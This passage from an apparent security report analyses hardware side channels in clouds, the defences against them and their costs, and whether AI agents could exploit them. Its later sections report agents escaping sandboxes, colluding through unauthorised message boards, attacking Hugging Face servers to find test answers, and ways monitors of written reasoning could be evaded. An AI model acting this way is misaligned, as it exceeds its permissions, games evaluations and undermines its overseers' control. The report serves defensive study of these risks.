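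Language models seem to run well with multithreading turned off. Chrapek and colleagues found that a model on Intel processors performed better when its confidential virtual machine had only one thread per core. Their PyTorch software ran only on the first thread of each core, and the second added noise. An operator who runs only such models on a machine may therefore lose nothing by turning multithreading off. A cloud provider would lose more, because it sells each thread as a virtual processor. One of Amazon's eight-core guests, for example, would go from 16 virtual processors to eight.

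Core scheduling is a compromise that keeps multithreading but lets only programs that trust each other share a core. On chips with multithreading, Amazon sells virtual processors in pairs so that different customers don't share a core. L1TF Reloaded bypassed this defence because the hypervisor also runs on the guest's core.

One proposal gives the hypervisor cores of its own, so guests never run on the same core as privileged code. Hertogh and colleagues consider this a comprehensive defence against speculative leaks within a core, including L1TF. They add that nobody has reported how it performs when virtual machines share hardware, as they do in clouds.

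### Removing secrets from the hypervisor's reach

Linux normally maps all of a machine's physical memory into the kernel's address space, in what developers call the direct map. This is convenient for programmers, but it lets an attacker who tricks the kernel into a speculative read target any guest's data. *More efficient removal of pages from the direct map* (Corbet, 2026) explains that removing a guest's memory from the map puts it beyond the reach of such reads.

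Amazon's hypervisor already works this way, which protected other guests there from L1TF Reloaded. Hertogh and colleagues had not checked the disk and network buffers for guest data, but AWS says that separate hardware handles this traffic, so the data in those buffers never enters the host's memory or its processor's caches. The hypervisor's own data still has to stay mapped.

Standard Linux has been slower to adopt the idea, though developers have circulated a version for KVM since July 2024. One concern is that the kernel describes its memory in a few very large blocks, and cutting pieces out of them slows address translation. Each change also forces every core to discard its stored translations.

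Jackman's *mm* (2026), a set of proposed changes to Linux's memory management, reduces the time spent discarding translations by keeping a pool of pages that are already out of the map. Jackman, a Google developer, tested it with Firecracker, Amazon's open-source software for small virtual machines. Filling a new guest's memory took 0.31 seconds, compared with 1.04 seconds when pages were removed the earlier way. A version that never discarded translations was no faster, so the proposal eliminates nearly all of that delay. The time saved matters most for agent sandboxes that operators create and delete many times an hour. The changes were still under review in July 2026.

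### Address space isolation

Google uses a more general method, address space isolation (ASI). The kernel runs most of the time with a reduced memory map that leaves out sensitive data. When it needs something that is missing, the processor raises a fault, and the kernel switches to the full map. Speculative execution alone cannot trigger this switch. Before untrusted code runs again, the kernel clears leftover data from the processor's internal buffers.

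Address-space isolation relies on the fact that speculative execution never causes a page fault, so a fault means that the kernel really needs the data. The kernel can then do its slow clearing only when it switches maps. Corbet (2022), in *A call to reconsider address-space isolation*, reports this from a talk by the developer Ofir Weisse, who put the overhead at 2% to 14%, depending on the benchmark, and said that fixing each new processor flaw would take "three-to-ten lines of code".

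The slowdown was much worse in a different test in early 2025, where programs reading files directly on the host, without a virtual machine, lost about 70% of their speed. The reduced map left out the page cache, where Linux keeps recently read files, so reading a file forced a switch to the full map. In August, *First steps for ASI (ASI is fast again)* (Jackman, 2025) described a prototype that maps file pages briefly when the kernel needs them.

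| Workload | Without ASI | With ASI | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random file reads from memory, on the host | 1,003,102 per second | 871,928 per second | 13.1% fewer reads |
| Compiling the Linux kernel, on the host | 34.84 seconds | 37.50 seconds | 7.6% longer |
| Compiling the Linux kernel, in a guest | 52.73 seconds | 55.80 seconds | 5.8% longer |

The fall from 70% to 13% is therefore progress on protecting ordinary programs and containers. It is little evidence about virtual machines, which were all Google used ASI for at the time, and Google had not run into the file-reading problem internally. Jackman called the results "kinda disappointing" and did not consider a 13% slowdown viable, but he attributed almost all of it to unnecessary switches that further work could remove. The tests also cleared the branch predictor at every switch to the full map, a precaution this processor does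 not currently need. Without that step, compiling on the host took 5.0% longer instead of 7.6%.

ASI is attractive mainly because it can stop attacks nobody has discovered yet. Its developers list the kinds of program that must be protected from one another and work out what the processor has to clear when it switches between them. In *Let's merge ASI* (2025), Jackman shows that applying these rules to a guest and its QEMU-like host software blocks VMScape without a special patch.

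Address space isolation (ASI) still leaves gaps. Developers have to decide which data is sensitive, and the Linux developer Dave Hansen objected in 2022 that this would burden every part of the kernel. Jackman's slides, *Address Space Isolation*, propose starting with the memory of users' programs, which would probably stop all existing attacks but is "obviously not watertight". They also describe multithreading as vulnerable throughout. Weisse's version would have paused the other thread on a core before mapping sensitive data, but in December 2025 this was still one of the later steps in Jackman's plan for Linux. ASI also does not limit what a neighbour can infer by timing the last-level cache.

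### Dedicated machines

When a customer rents a whole machine, no other customer shares any of its hardware, including the last-level cache and the path to memory. Even the cheapest machine, at $323 a month, is expensive for one small sandbox. But that price is small compared with the cost of the GPUs that run a large model, and developers who would use every core of a machine anyway pay little extra to have it to themselves.

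Renting half a server costs less than renting all of it and gives part of the same protection. AWS says that on a typical Amazon server with two Intel processors, a guest half the largest size fills one processor and doesn't share its last-level cache. Smaller guests may share one. Renting half is still weaker protection than renting the whole machine, because the two halves have some hardware in common, and researchers have signalled between GPUs through a host's memory.

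Dedicated hardware protects a customer from other customers' programs but not from its own. If a developer runs an untrusted agent on the same dedicated machine as a guest that holds valuable keys, the agent is in the same position as the attacker in L1TF Reloaded. The provider also still controls the host, so every attack by a hostile hypervisor works on a dedicated machine, and works better because no other customers create noise.

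### Time protection

Operating systems already divide memory among programs, and time protection extends this division to the hardware that affects a program's speed. The system gives each program its own part of the shared cache, clears the state of any hardware the programs use in turn when it switches between them, and makes each switch take a fixed time. If the time varied, it would leak information, because clearing takes longer when the previous program has changed more data. Researchers have built this into seL4, a small kernel for high-security systems.

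If clearing a core takes between 20 and 100 microseconds, depending on what the last guest did, the system has to allow 100 microseconds every time. At 100 switches a second, this uses 1% of the core's time. Dividing the cache can reduce performance more. A guest limited to a quarter of the cache fetches more of its data from main memory, while the rest of the cache may be idle.

Time protection suits a developer who runs several agents on one machine and wants to stop them signalling to one another. It cannot easily divide the connection to main memory, so programs sharing it can still slow each other down. It also depends on an honest host, since the host sets the limits. On AMD's confidential virtual machines, a hostile host got a clearer side-channel signal by restricting the guest's cache.

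### Changing the protected program

If the host is hostile, the owner of the secret can change only the software inside the TEE. The usual defence for encryption is constant-time code. AWS's encryption library s2n-tls includes measures that even out its timing, and AWS has used mathematical proofs to check that secrets have a negligible effect on that timing. Such proofs are feasible because the routines are short.

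Oblivious memory access hides which piece of data a program is using. The simplest version reads every entry in a table and keeps the right one. For a 256-byte table in an encryption routine, this means reading four 64-byte blocks of memory instead of one. More elaborate methods avoid reading all the data by repeatedly shuffling it.

It is hard to make a language model do the same work for every input, because its speed depends on doing different work for different text. If a model's answers average 300 tokens and can run to 4,000, the service would have to generate 4,000 tokens every time to hide their length, about 13 times the average. A mixture-of-experts model that uses 8 of its 256 experts for each token would have to run all 256 to hide its choice, doing 32 times the work in that part of the model. The tokenizer would also need rewriting, because it matches pieces of text of varying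 length.

Some individual steps are easier to protect. In a model with 128,000 possible tokens and 4,096 two-byte numbers for each, the table that turns tokens into numbers takes up about one gigabyte. Reading the whole table for every token would hide which entry the model used. An eight-billion-parameter model that stores its weights in two bytes each already reads about 16 gigabytes to produce one token, so this would add about 6% to the data it reads. A developer could therefore close this leak, though the length of the answers would still be visible. CloakLM, which scatters a model's weights around GPU memory, also changes only part of the software, and it assumes an honest host.

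Zhang, Cheu and colleagues regard constant-time code as impractical for general software and recommend fitting the defence to the service. For statistics about many people, they use differential privacy, which limits how much any one person's data can change what an attacker observes:

P[V(X) ∈ Y] ≤ e^ε · P[V(X′) ∈ Y] + δ

X and X′ are two datasets that differ in one person's contribution. V is everything the attacker can observe, which here includes page and cache activity as well as the published result, and Y is any set of possible observations. Small values of ε and δ mean strong privacy. With ε at 0.1 and δ at 0, changing one person's contribution can make any observation at most about 11% more likely. A program can achieve this by adding random amounts of extra work. The method hides one contribution among many, so it does not help a user whose whole conversation is the secret.

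### Ciphertext hiding and virtualised counters

Even constant-time, oblivious code leaked information on SEV-SNP, because the host could see which encrypted values had changed. AMD has offered software workarounds, but Zhang, Cheu and colleagues say these make constant-time programming even harder. Zen 5 processors address the problem in hardware with two features. Ciphertext hiding stops the host from reading a guest's encrypted memory, and virtualised performance counters give the guest its own counts, which the host can no longer read.

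These features help key handling more than they help inference. A well-written encryption routine already hides its memory accesses, so removing the ciphertext and counter channels closes most of the remaining leaks. But a tokenizer still reveals its text through pages and caches.

A sensible design therefore uses a small constant-time program to handle the decryption key and never gives the much larger inference software access to it. This protects the stored copy of the weights reasonably well against a host that uses software to observe the system, but users' prompts remain exposed.

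### The running cost of a TEE

Measurements of language models in TEEs differ widely.

| Set-up | Model | Loss of throughput |
|---|---|---|
| Intel TDX or SGX, one processor | Llama 2 | About 5% to 11% |
| Intel TDX, two processors | Llama 2 | 12% to 24% |
| Nvidia H100 GPU | Llama 2 | 4% to 8% |
| Intel TDX with an Nvidia H200 GPU | Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 35% to 63% |

Chrapek and colleagues produced the first three results. Overhead was higher with two processors because the link between them has to encrypt everything that crosses it and the TDX drivers placed data poorly between the two. The last result comes from Schambach, Arnautov and colleagues (2026), in *ENCLAVEX*. They measured the largest loss when the GPU handled one request at a time and the smallest when it handled 64 together. The delay before the first token of an answer grew by 11% to 38%.

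The H200 and H100 results may differ because the two studies used different software, models and number formats. A fast GPU running a small model also spends little time on each token, so a fixed delay takes up a larger share of the total. Half a millisecond of encryption adds 5% to a step that takes ten milliseconds and 25% to one that takes two. A company serving a large model to many users at once should expect a performance loss nearer the lower figures.

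Other workloads can have higher overheads. *Confidential VMs Explained* (Misono, Stavrakakis and colleagues, 2025) found that confidential virtual machines could take more than twice as long to start as ordinary ones, and that heavy network traffic could lose up to 60% of its speed. In the worst case, a program whose virtual processors repeatedly slept and woke had an overhead of 431%, though having the guest wait actively instead of sleeping could reduce this. The slower start would affect short-lived agent sandboxes most.

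The TEE's overhead comes mainly from encrypting memory, managing the guest's private pages, and copying data through encrypted buffers on its way to devices, none of which protects against side channels. The program inside still accesses the same addresses in the same order, and its running time still depends on those accesses. Schambach and colleagues exclude side channels from their threat model, although the software they build on includes some measures against cache attacks and Spectre. To stop the inference itself from leaking information, an owner would also have to pad answers and run unused experts, which would add to the TEE's overhead.

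### Limiting what can leave

RAND and the draft standard by Thiergart and colleagues both call for a limit on how much data can leave the systems that hold the weights. This limit works no matter which channel carried the data inside the machine.

The limit has to leave room for the service's real output. Suppose a group of machines generates 10,000 tokens a second for its users, at about four bytes each, and the developer caps outbound traffic at that rate, 40 kilobytes per second. A thief who took over the entire connection would need about 290 days to send a one-terabyte model, and users would get no answers in the meantime. If the thief could hide stolen data in only 1% of the output, the theft would take 79 years. Storing the model at four bits per parameter would cut the 79 years to about 20.

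A 32-byte key would get out through the same 1% in less than a tenth of a second. The limit still helps if the encrypted weights file is also behind it, but not if another copy of the file is in ordinary cloud storage.

A limit on outbound data works only if every route out leads to a network that the developer monitors. In a public cloud, an agent could signal through the cache to an accomplice's virtual machine, which has its own internet connection. Renting the whole machine keeps the accomplice off it. A hostile cloud operator is harder to stop because it runs the network and can carry the data out another way. Outbound limits therefore work much better in a developer's own building than on a rented server. They also suit machines that only serve answers better than agents that need to upload files or browse freely.

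### The defences compared

The costs below come from different machines and workloads, so they indicate scale and do not rank the defences.

| Defence | Channel stopped | Channel left | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clearing state between guests | Traces in a core's private caches and predictor | Last-level cache; a second program on the core | VMScape patch: from nothing to 12.5% of network throughput |
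| Core scheduling, or multithreading off | Leaks between guests running on one core at the same time | Last-level cache; with core scheduling, the host's data | Varies; possibly nothing for language models on processors |
| Unmapping guest memory | Speculative reads of guests' memory through the hypervisor | The hypervisor's own data; cache timing | Slower creation of guests |
| Address space isolation | Speculative reads of data marked as sensitive | A second program on the core; unmarked data; cache timing | 5.8% for compiling in a guest; 13.1% for file reads on the host |
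| Dedicated machine | Signals to and from other customers | The customer's own guests; a hostile host; physical attacks | From $323 a month |
| Time protection | Cache timing between guests | Competition for main memory; a hostile host | Less cache for each guest; slower switching |
| Constant-time and oblivious code | Timing and memory accesses that depend on a secret | Visible ciphertext; flaws that expose memory contents | Small for keys; potentially many times the work for whole models |
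| Ciphertext hiding and virtualised counters | The host's view of encrypted values and event counts | Pages and caches; recordings of the memory bus | Zen 5 processors and a hypervisor that supports them |
| TEE | Direct reading of memory by the host | Pages and caches; physical attacks | 4% to 63% of a language model's throughput |
| Outbound traffic limit | Bulk theft through any channel that ends at the monitored network | Keys and short messages; receivers with their own connection | Less room for legitimate traffic |

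## What a capable model could plausibly exploit

Human specialists developed the attacks described so far. Whether an AI model could use them depends on its skill and position, because most channels require a program running in a particular place. A model that only answers questions has access to very different channels from an agent inside a virtual machine or a model advising a dishonest cloud operator.

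### Four positions

| Position | Published channels available | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|
| A model that only returns text | None directly | A way to run programs and time them |
| An agent running code in a guest | Timing of shared caches, memory and storage; flaws that expose memory contents, on affected machines without the fixes | A worthwhile victim on the same machine, or an accomplice to receive a message |
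| Several agents on shared machines | The same, plus covert channels to one another | A connection to the outside |
| A model helping a person who controls the host | All of these, plus page tracking, event counters, visible ciphertext and forged attestation; physical attacks if the person can reach the server | Mainly expertise |

A model that only returns text can't exploit any of the published channels by itself, because it can't run programs, but it can write attack code for a person to run. If a developer's system runs the model's code automatically, the model is effectively an agent.

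An agent in a guest can do whatever a malicious cloud customer could do from the same position. How much it gains depends on what else is running on the machine. If the machine holds only the operator's other test sandboxes, there may be nothing worth stealing. The agent can send a message out only if there is a receiver on the same machine.

Several agents on one machine can receive one another's covert messages. Even if none of them has an outside connection and the messages stay within the group, this can do harm. Operators often run many agents in parallel on the assumption that they work independently, and agents that can communicate could share test answers or a stolen password. Such messages are short enough to send over a slow channel. At 50 bits per second, the rate of one covert channel between GPUs, 200 characters take 32 seconds.

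A person who controls the host has by far the widest choice of attacks. A model could supply this person with knowledge without having any hostile aims, since the person already has the motive and the access. Sceptics have long argued that hardware attacks are impractical partly because they require expert knowledge of processors, so a model that supplied this knowledge would weaken their argument.

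### Reproducing known attacks

In the most direct test of this skill, *uGen* (Dipta, Tiemann and colleagues, 2026) asked three models to write working demonstrations of two well-known attacks: a version of Spectre and a standard cache-timing attack. The models worked first without outside knowledge, then with written notes on the attacks. In both cases, they could compile and run their programs and measure the processor.

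| Model and release date | Spectre, without notes | Spectre, with notes | Cache timing, without notes | Cache timing, with notes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, May 2024 | 20% | 60% | 0% | 70% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, May 2025 | 0% | 90% | 0% | 70% |
| Qwen3-Coder, July 2025 | 0% | 70% | 0% | 80% |

Each figure is the share of ten runs that produced a working program on an AMD processor. With notes, the models also succeeded in 60% to 100% of runs across Intel, AMD and ARM chips. Runs with notes cost $1.15 to $3.01 on average and took about four to seven minutes.

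The notes drew on attacks that already worked. GPT-4o needed eight notes for Spectre, and experts had to revise five of them. Claude needed five notes, none of which required an expert. The results therefore show that these models could reproduce a known attack with good instructions, which is much easier than finding a new one.

The researchers also set a modest standard for success. The Spectre program had to recover at least half the bytes of a secret from sample code that the researchers had described to the model. The cache program only had to detect a timing difference of five processor cycles when the sample code ran. Neither test required the model to find a victim in another guest or search a large memory for a key, which was the slowest part of L1TF Reloaded.

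Models also had trouble recognising their own failures. When Qwen3-Coder worked alone and without notes, it often blamed a failed attack on noise or on the processor's protections, and wrongly concluded that its program was sound. Failure is especially hard to recognise in timing attacks, because a program can run without errors and still reveal nothing. An agent trying to break out of a container can usually tell more easily whether it has succeeded, because it either can or can't read a file on the host.

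### Studying unfamiliar hardware

An attacker also has to learn how the target processor behaves, and manufacturers don't publish all the details. *ProcReverser* (Lyu, Qiu et al., 2026) automated this work with agents using Zhipu AI's GLM-5.3-Flash. The agents designed experiments, wrote and ran the test programs, and interpreted the measurements. They investigated properties relevant to Spectre, such as whether a processor predicts a certain kind of branch.

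| Target | Questions scored | Correct at the first attempt | Correct at least once in five attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| XuanTie C910, a commercial chip | 16 | 81.3% | 93.8% |
| A simulated processor in the gem5 simulator | 20 | 83.0% | 100% |

The result for the simulated processor is more convincing than the one for the C910. Public documents and earlier studies contain the answers for the C910, and some of those answers may have been in the model's training data. The researchers changed the simulated processor's settings and hid them from the agents, so the agents had to rely on measurement.

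The agents stole no secrets, and all the targets used RISC-V, an open processor design much less common in data centres than Intel's and AMD's. Lyu and colleagues also found that the agents tended to settle on one explanation without running the controls needed to rule out others. The researchers added a program that checks the measurements against predictions the agents made in advance. Defenders can also use such a system, for example to test whether a fix works on a particular chip.

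Models can also help find unreported channels. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Side-Channel Analysis*, used a model to search Apple's documentation for information that an ordinary iPhone app can read and that might reveal what the user is doing. After automatic checks, 39 previously unreported signals remained. Using only new signals, an app could tell which of 100 websites a user was visiting with 90.1% accuracy. Adding known signals raised the accuracy to 96.7%.

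These signals come from the operating system and don't cross the boundary between virtual machines, so the study is most relevant to an agent that runs directly on someone's own device. It also shows the limits of blocking known channels one at a time, since the new signals alone revealed nearly as much as the full set.

### How far newer models have moved

uGen's figures without notes are a poor guide to current models. GPT-4o is two and a half years old, and the other two models came out in mid-2025. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* reported preliminary evidence that its Astra model might meet the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity in the company's own safety framework.

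In October 2026, OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* reported that agents the company had assigned to test its defences communicated through shared hardware, even though the company had isolated them from one another.

Tom's Hardware notes that the agents did this when asked, so the finding demonstrates their ability without showing that they would have tried on their own. The agents were also cooperating, so the finding does not establish that a model could carry out an attack like L1TF Reloaded against a stranger's web server.

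### Easier ways out of a sandbox

An agent trying to escape its sandbox usually has simpler options than a side channel. *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* (Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues, 2026) tests some of these options with SandboxEscapeBench, a set of 18 containers, each with a known weakness added on purpose. Some weaknesses are configuration mistakes and others are software bugs. The agent is told that it is in a container and has to escape, but not which weakness is present.

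In the original tests, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 escaped in about half of their attempts. They did well on problems that a security professional could solve within 30 minutes. They succeeded 40% of the time on problems of medium difficulty and never on the two hardest levels. Many attempts cost about $1.

The benchmark became too easy within two months of publication. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, solved every problem at least once in five attempts. Part of the improvement may come from a larger token budget, which was 100 million per attempt for the newer models and 2.5 million for the older ones. All 14 of Mythos Preview's failed attempts ended when the agent crashed its own sandbox.

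Scores on such tests depend on willingness as well as ability, so a low score can mean that a model declined to continue. GPT-5.2 escaped in 27% of attempts, compared with 50% for the older GPT-5. In 92% of its failures, GPT-5.2 stopped before using up its budget, and in many attempts it raised objections or asked for authorisation. Claude Opus 4.5 never stopped early.

The benchmark doesn't measure how often an agent would escape from a well-maintained system, because the researchers supplied the weaknesses and nobody was watching for attacks. But the agents also found four ways out that the researchers had not intended. Two used default login details for the virtual machine around the container. Careful specialists had built these sandboxes to test escapes, so similar mistakes are likely in sandboxes that developers set up in a hurry.

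Marchand and colleagues left hardware side channels out of the benchmark, arguing that these need special equipment and timing conditions that don't suit a standard test. Physical attacks do need special equipment, but an agent can time a cache or exploit many processor flaws with software alone. The timing objection is stronger, because results would vary with the machine and the other workloads sharing it. Because of the omission, there is no comparable public score for escaping through hardware.

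The benchmark does not test escapes from virtual machines. But the model in Trail of Bits' report escaped one through software flaws, and OpenAI lists escapes from hardened virtual machines among the findings of its October exercise. Models have therefore got past both kinds of barrier without using a side channel.

### The evaluation incidents of 2026

The most serious known incident began during OpenAI's own training and testing. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) describes how, on May 12, agents that were supposed to be isolated began leaving messages for one another in an internal service that supplied their software packages. Later that month, an agent used the same service to reach the internet.

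In July, agents taking a difficult hacking test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, apparently to find the test's answers. They ran commands on dozens of its servers and obtained some private data. They also gained administrator access to an OpenAI cluster that supported the company's research virtual machines. OpenAI says the incident did not affect its customers' data.

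According to Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies the control of AI systems, about 1,200 of the agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 took part in the attack on Hugging Face. Redwood investigated the incident with METR, whose *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) says the investigators worked at OpenAI's premises for six days.

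OpenAI writes that the agents communicated through "side channels", by which it means shared software services. The published accounts of the incident do not mention hardware channels. The agents had little need for one, because a message in a shared service stays there until someone deletes it, and any agent with access can read it from any machine. A signal through a processor's cache reaches only a program that is listening on the same machine at that moment, so it would have been of little use for coordinating 1,200 agents, though it could still connect two.

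On July 28, the UK's AI Security Institute noticed unusual data transfers during an evaluation of OpenAI models and contained the activity within about an hour, according to OpenAI. The next day, the evaluation company Irregular told OpenAI about an incident in its own tests.

Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026) reports that agents identifying themselves as OpenAI's posted 18,000 messages to a German website over six weeks. The agents shared test answers and discussed ways around sandbox restrictions. The researchers who found the messages thought they probably came from internal testing.

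The models in these cases had some of their usual safeguards switched off because the testers wanted to measure the models' capabilities, according to OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face incident. A released model with its safeguards in place might behave differently. But a developer most needs its sandbox to contain the model during an evaluation, when it doesn't yet know what the model can do.

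### Do side channels matter while software is easier to break?

There is a strong case for treating side channels as a minor problem when a single agent runs in a guest. A configuration mistake can give the agent control of the host for about a dollar's worth of computation. A side channel gives it far less, and only if the agent shares a vulnerable processor with a workload worth spying on. An operator with a limited budget should fix the software first.

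Operators can patch software bugs, but shared hardware stays in place for years. All the bugs in SandboxEscapeBench are known, so an operator can remove them by installing updates and checking the configuration, but L1TF will remain in the affected processors until someone replaces them. As software improves, the remaining hardware channels should make up a larger share of what an agent can exploit.

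The incidents weaken this contrast. OpenAI had rebuilt its package service by July 8, which removed the agents' messages, but that same day agents set up a new message board and got back onto the internet. They also found previously unknown flaws in Hugging Face's software. Patching one bug achieves little if the agents can soon find another. The contrast is also weaker because an operator can keep sandboxes from sharing hardware by giving each one its own machine. This costs too much for thousands of short-lived sandboxes but is affordable for a few dangerous tests.

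Hardware channels are also harder to detect than software attacks, which may be their main advantage for an agent under surveillance. Software attacks often have visible effects. Mythos Preview crashed its sandboxes, heavy use by OpenAI's agents brought down the package service on July 4, and the AI Security Institute noticed unusual data transfers. A signal between two guests on one machine, however, creates no network traffic or shared files to inspect. Amazon and Google failed to detect months of L1TF Reloaded testing on their clouds.

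But software channels can go unnoticed for a long time too. An OpenAI team saw some of the agents' messages in late May, yet the people who dealt with the July outage did not understand their significance. The alert from OpenAI's security monitoring that led to the full discovery came only on July 19, nearly ten weeks after the first message. The agents had been writing to each other in plain words on a service that OpenAI ran. An agent facing this level of monitoring would gain little from a better-hidden channel.

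When an operator stops several agents from communicating over the network or through shared services, the hardware may be their only remaining connection, and OpenAI's October finding shows that agents can use it. A developer who needs such agents to stay isolated from each other, for example because one is supposed to check another's work, already has reason to worry about hardware channels.

Side channels are now worth the effort for someone who controls the host of a victim's confidential virtual machine, because vendors patch flaws that break the machine's protection but leave most side channels open. A model could make the public toolkit for observing AMD's confidential virtual machines easier to use. However, uGen did not test this kind of attack, and ProcReverser's agents did not control a host.

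People who want such help may be able to get it from an open model instead of persuading a well-guarded commercial one. Qwen3-Coder, which succeeded in 70% to 80% of uGen's runs with notes, is openly available, so users can run it without the developer's supervision. An OpenAI speaker predicts in Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026) that attackers will soon deliberately deploy groups of agents to do what OpenAI's agents did by accident.

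### Would a model choose a hidden channel?

There is good evidence that agents will communicate without permission when it helps them with a task. Nobody told the agents in the Hugging Face incident to set up a message board. OpenAI thinks the behaviour carried over from training in which agents were allowed to work together, and it found that unauthorised communication became more common during a training run. The agents were mostly trying to pass their tests. During the attack, 93% of the tasks they discussed on the message board came from a group of 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved.

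An agent that behaves this way might turn to shared hardware if it found every software route closed. But a hardware channel is much harder to find by accident. OpenAI found that unauthorised communication often began when one agent saved a note for its own use and another came across it. A signal in a cache leaves no such record, so two agents would have to look for it at the same time and interpret it in the same way. Copies of the same model might settle on the same scheme without discussing it, but this is conjecture.

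It is also conjecture that a model would choose a hardware channel specifically to hide from its developers. The model would have to understand how they monitor it, prefer a slow and unreliable channel for its secrecy, and keep its plan hidden. The agents in the July incident were persistent but not especially secretive. They caused an outage, interfered with each other's work, and discussed their plans openly in messages and written reasoning.

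That openness gives developers another way to catch a hidden channel. Models usually write out their reasoning before they act, and OpenAI used automated monitors to search this text for signs of unauthorised communication. In May, the agent that left the first message had written that it "could communicate by uploading note". An agent planning to signal through a processor would probably also have to work out the details in writing, because the task is difficult, so a monitor could notice the plan even if no instrument could detect the signal. But OpenAI did most of this searching after the incident, and says it is now spending much more on monitoring so that it can intervene sooner. The method also stops working if a model learns to leave such plans out of its written reasoning.
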